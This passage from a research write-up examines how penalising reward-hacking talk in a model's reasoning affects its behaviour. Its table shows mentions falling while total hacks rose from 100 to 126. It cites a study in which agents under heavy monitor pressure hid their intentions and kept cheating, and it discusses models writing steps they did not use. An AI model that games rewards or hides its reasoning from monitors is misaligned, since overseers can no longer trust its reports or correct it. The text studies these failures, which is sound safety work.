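Taken together, these figures show how misleading the text had become. If the features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

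| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The problem had grown by a quarter, but someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed these mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, which could have increased during training anyway.

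Light training pressure may help. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, a second language model checks a programming agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Including its verdict in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the pressure was low. Under heavier pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

### How far the finding applies to step grades

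A penalty on shortcuts and a grade for correctness act on different kinds of text. When a programming agent writes "I will just return the value that the test expects", the sentence only describes the shortcut, which is in the code. The agent can drop the sentence to avoid the penalty and still cheat. In a mathematical solution, much of the text is the work itself. If the model deletes the incorrect line "12 × 3 = 36 groups", it still needs a correct one to get from 12 pens to a price, and learning to write that line usually means learning to solve the problem.

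The difference is smaller for models that can answer without any working, like those in *Curing Miracle Steps*. Such a model could write steps that the grader accepts but that it didn't use to reach its answer. This would raise its step scores without improving the reasoning behind the answer.

Grades can also make a model less likely to show its mistakes. *SCOPE-RL* penalises reversions, so a model can get a higher reward by abandoning fewer ideas or by leaving the abandoned ones out of the text. The share of useful steps rose from 57 to 65 percent in the DAPO-Math run, but a judge measured this from the text, using the same five labels as the reward. Three experts also preferred the new solutions to GRPO's in 70.5 percent of 200 comparisons where both answers were right. They also judged only the written solutions, so their preference shows that the writing became clearer, but not whether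 it recorded the model's reasoning more faithfully.

The risk is lowest where the grader sees actions instead of descriptions. DM-PRM's scoring model reads a log of what the agent did and what happened next, so the agent gains nothing by leaving something unsaid. Google's finding applies most directly when a developer grades the private reasoning a model writes before its answer and rewards it for containing no bad steps. Google's run did not involve grades for correctness, so its figures cannot be used to predict how much a model would hide under step grading. Researchers could measure that by changing a step partway through a solution and checking whether the final answer changes with it, before and after training on step scores. If the answer follows the altered step less often after training, the model has come to rely less on its written steps.
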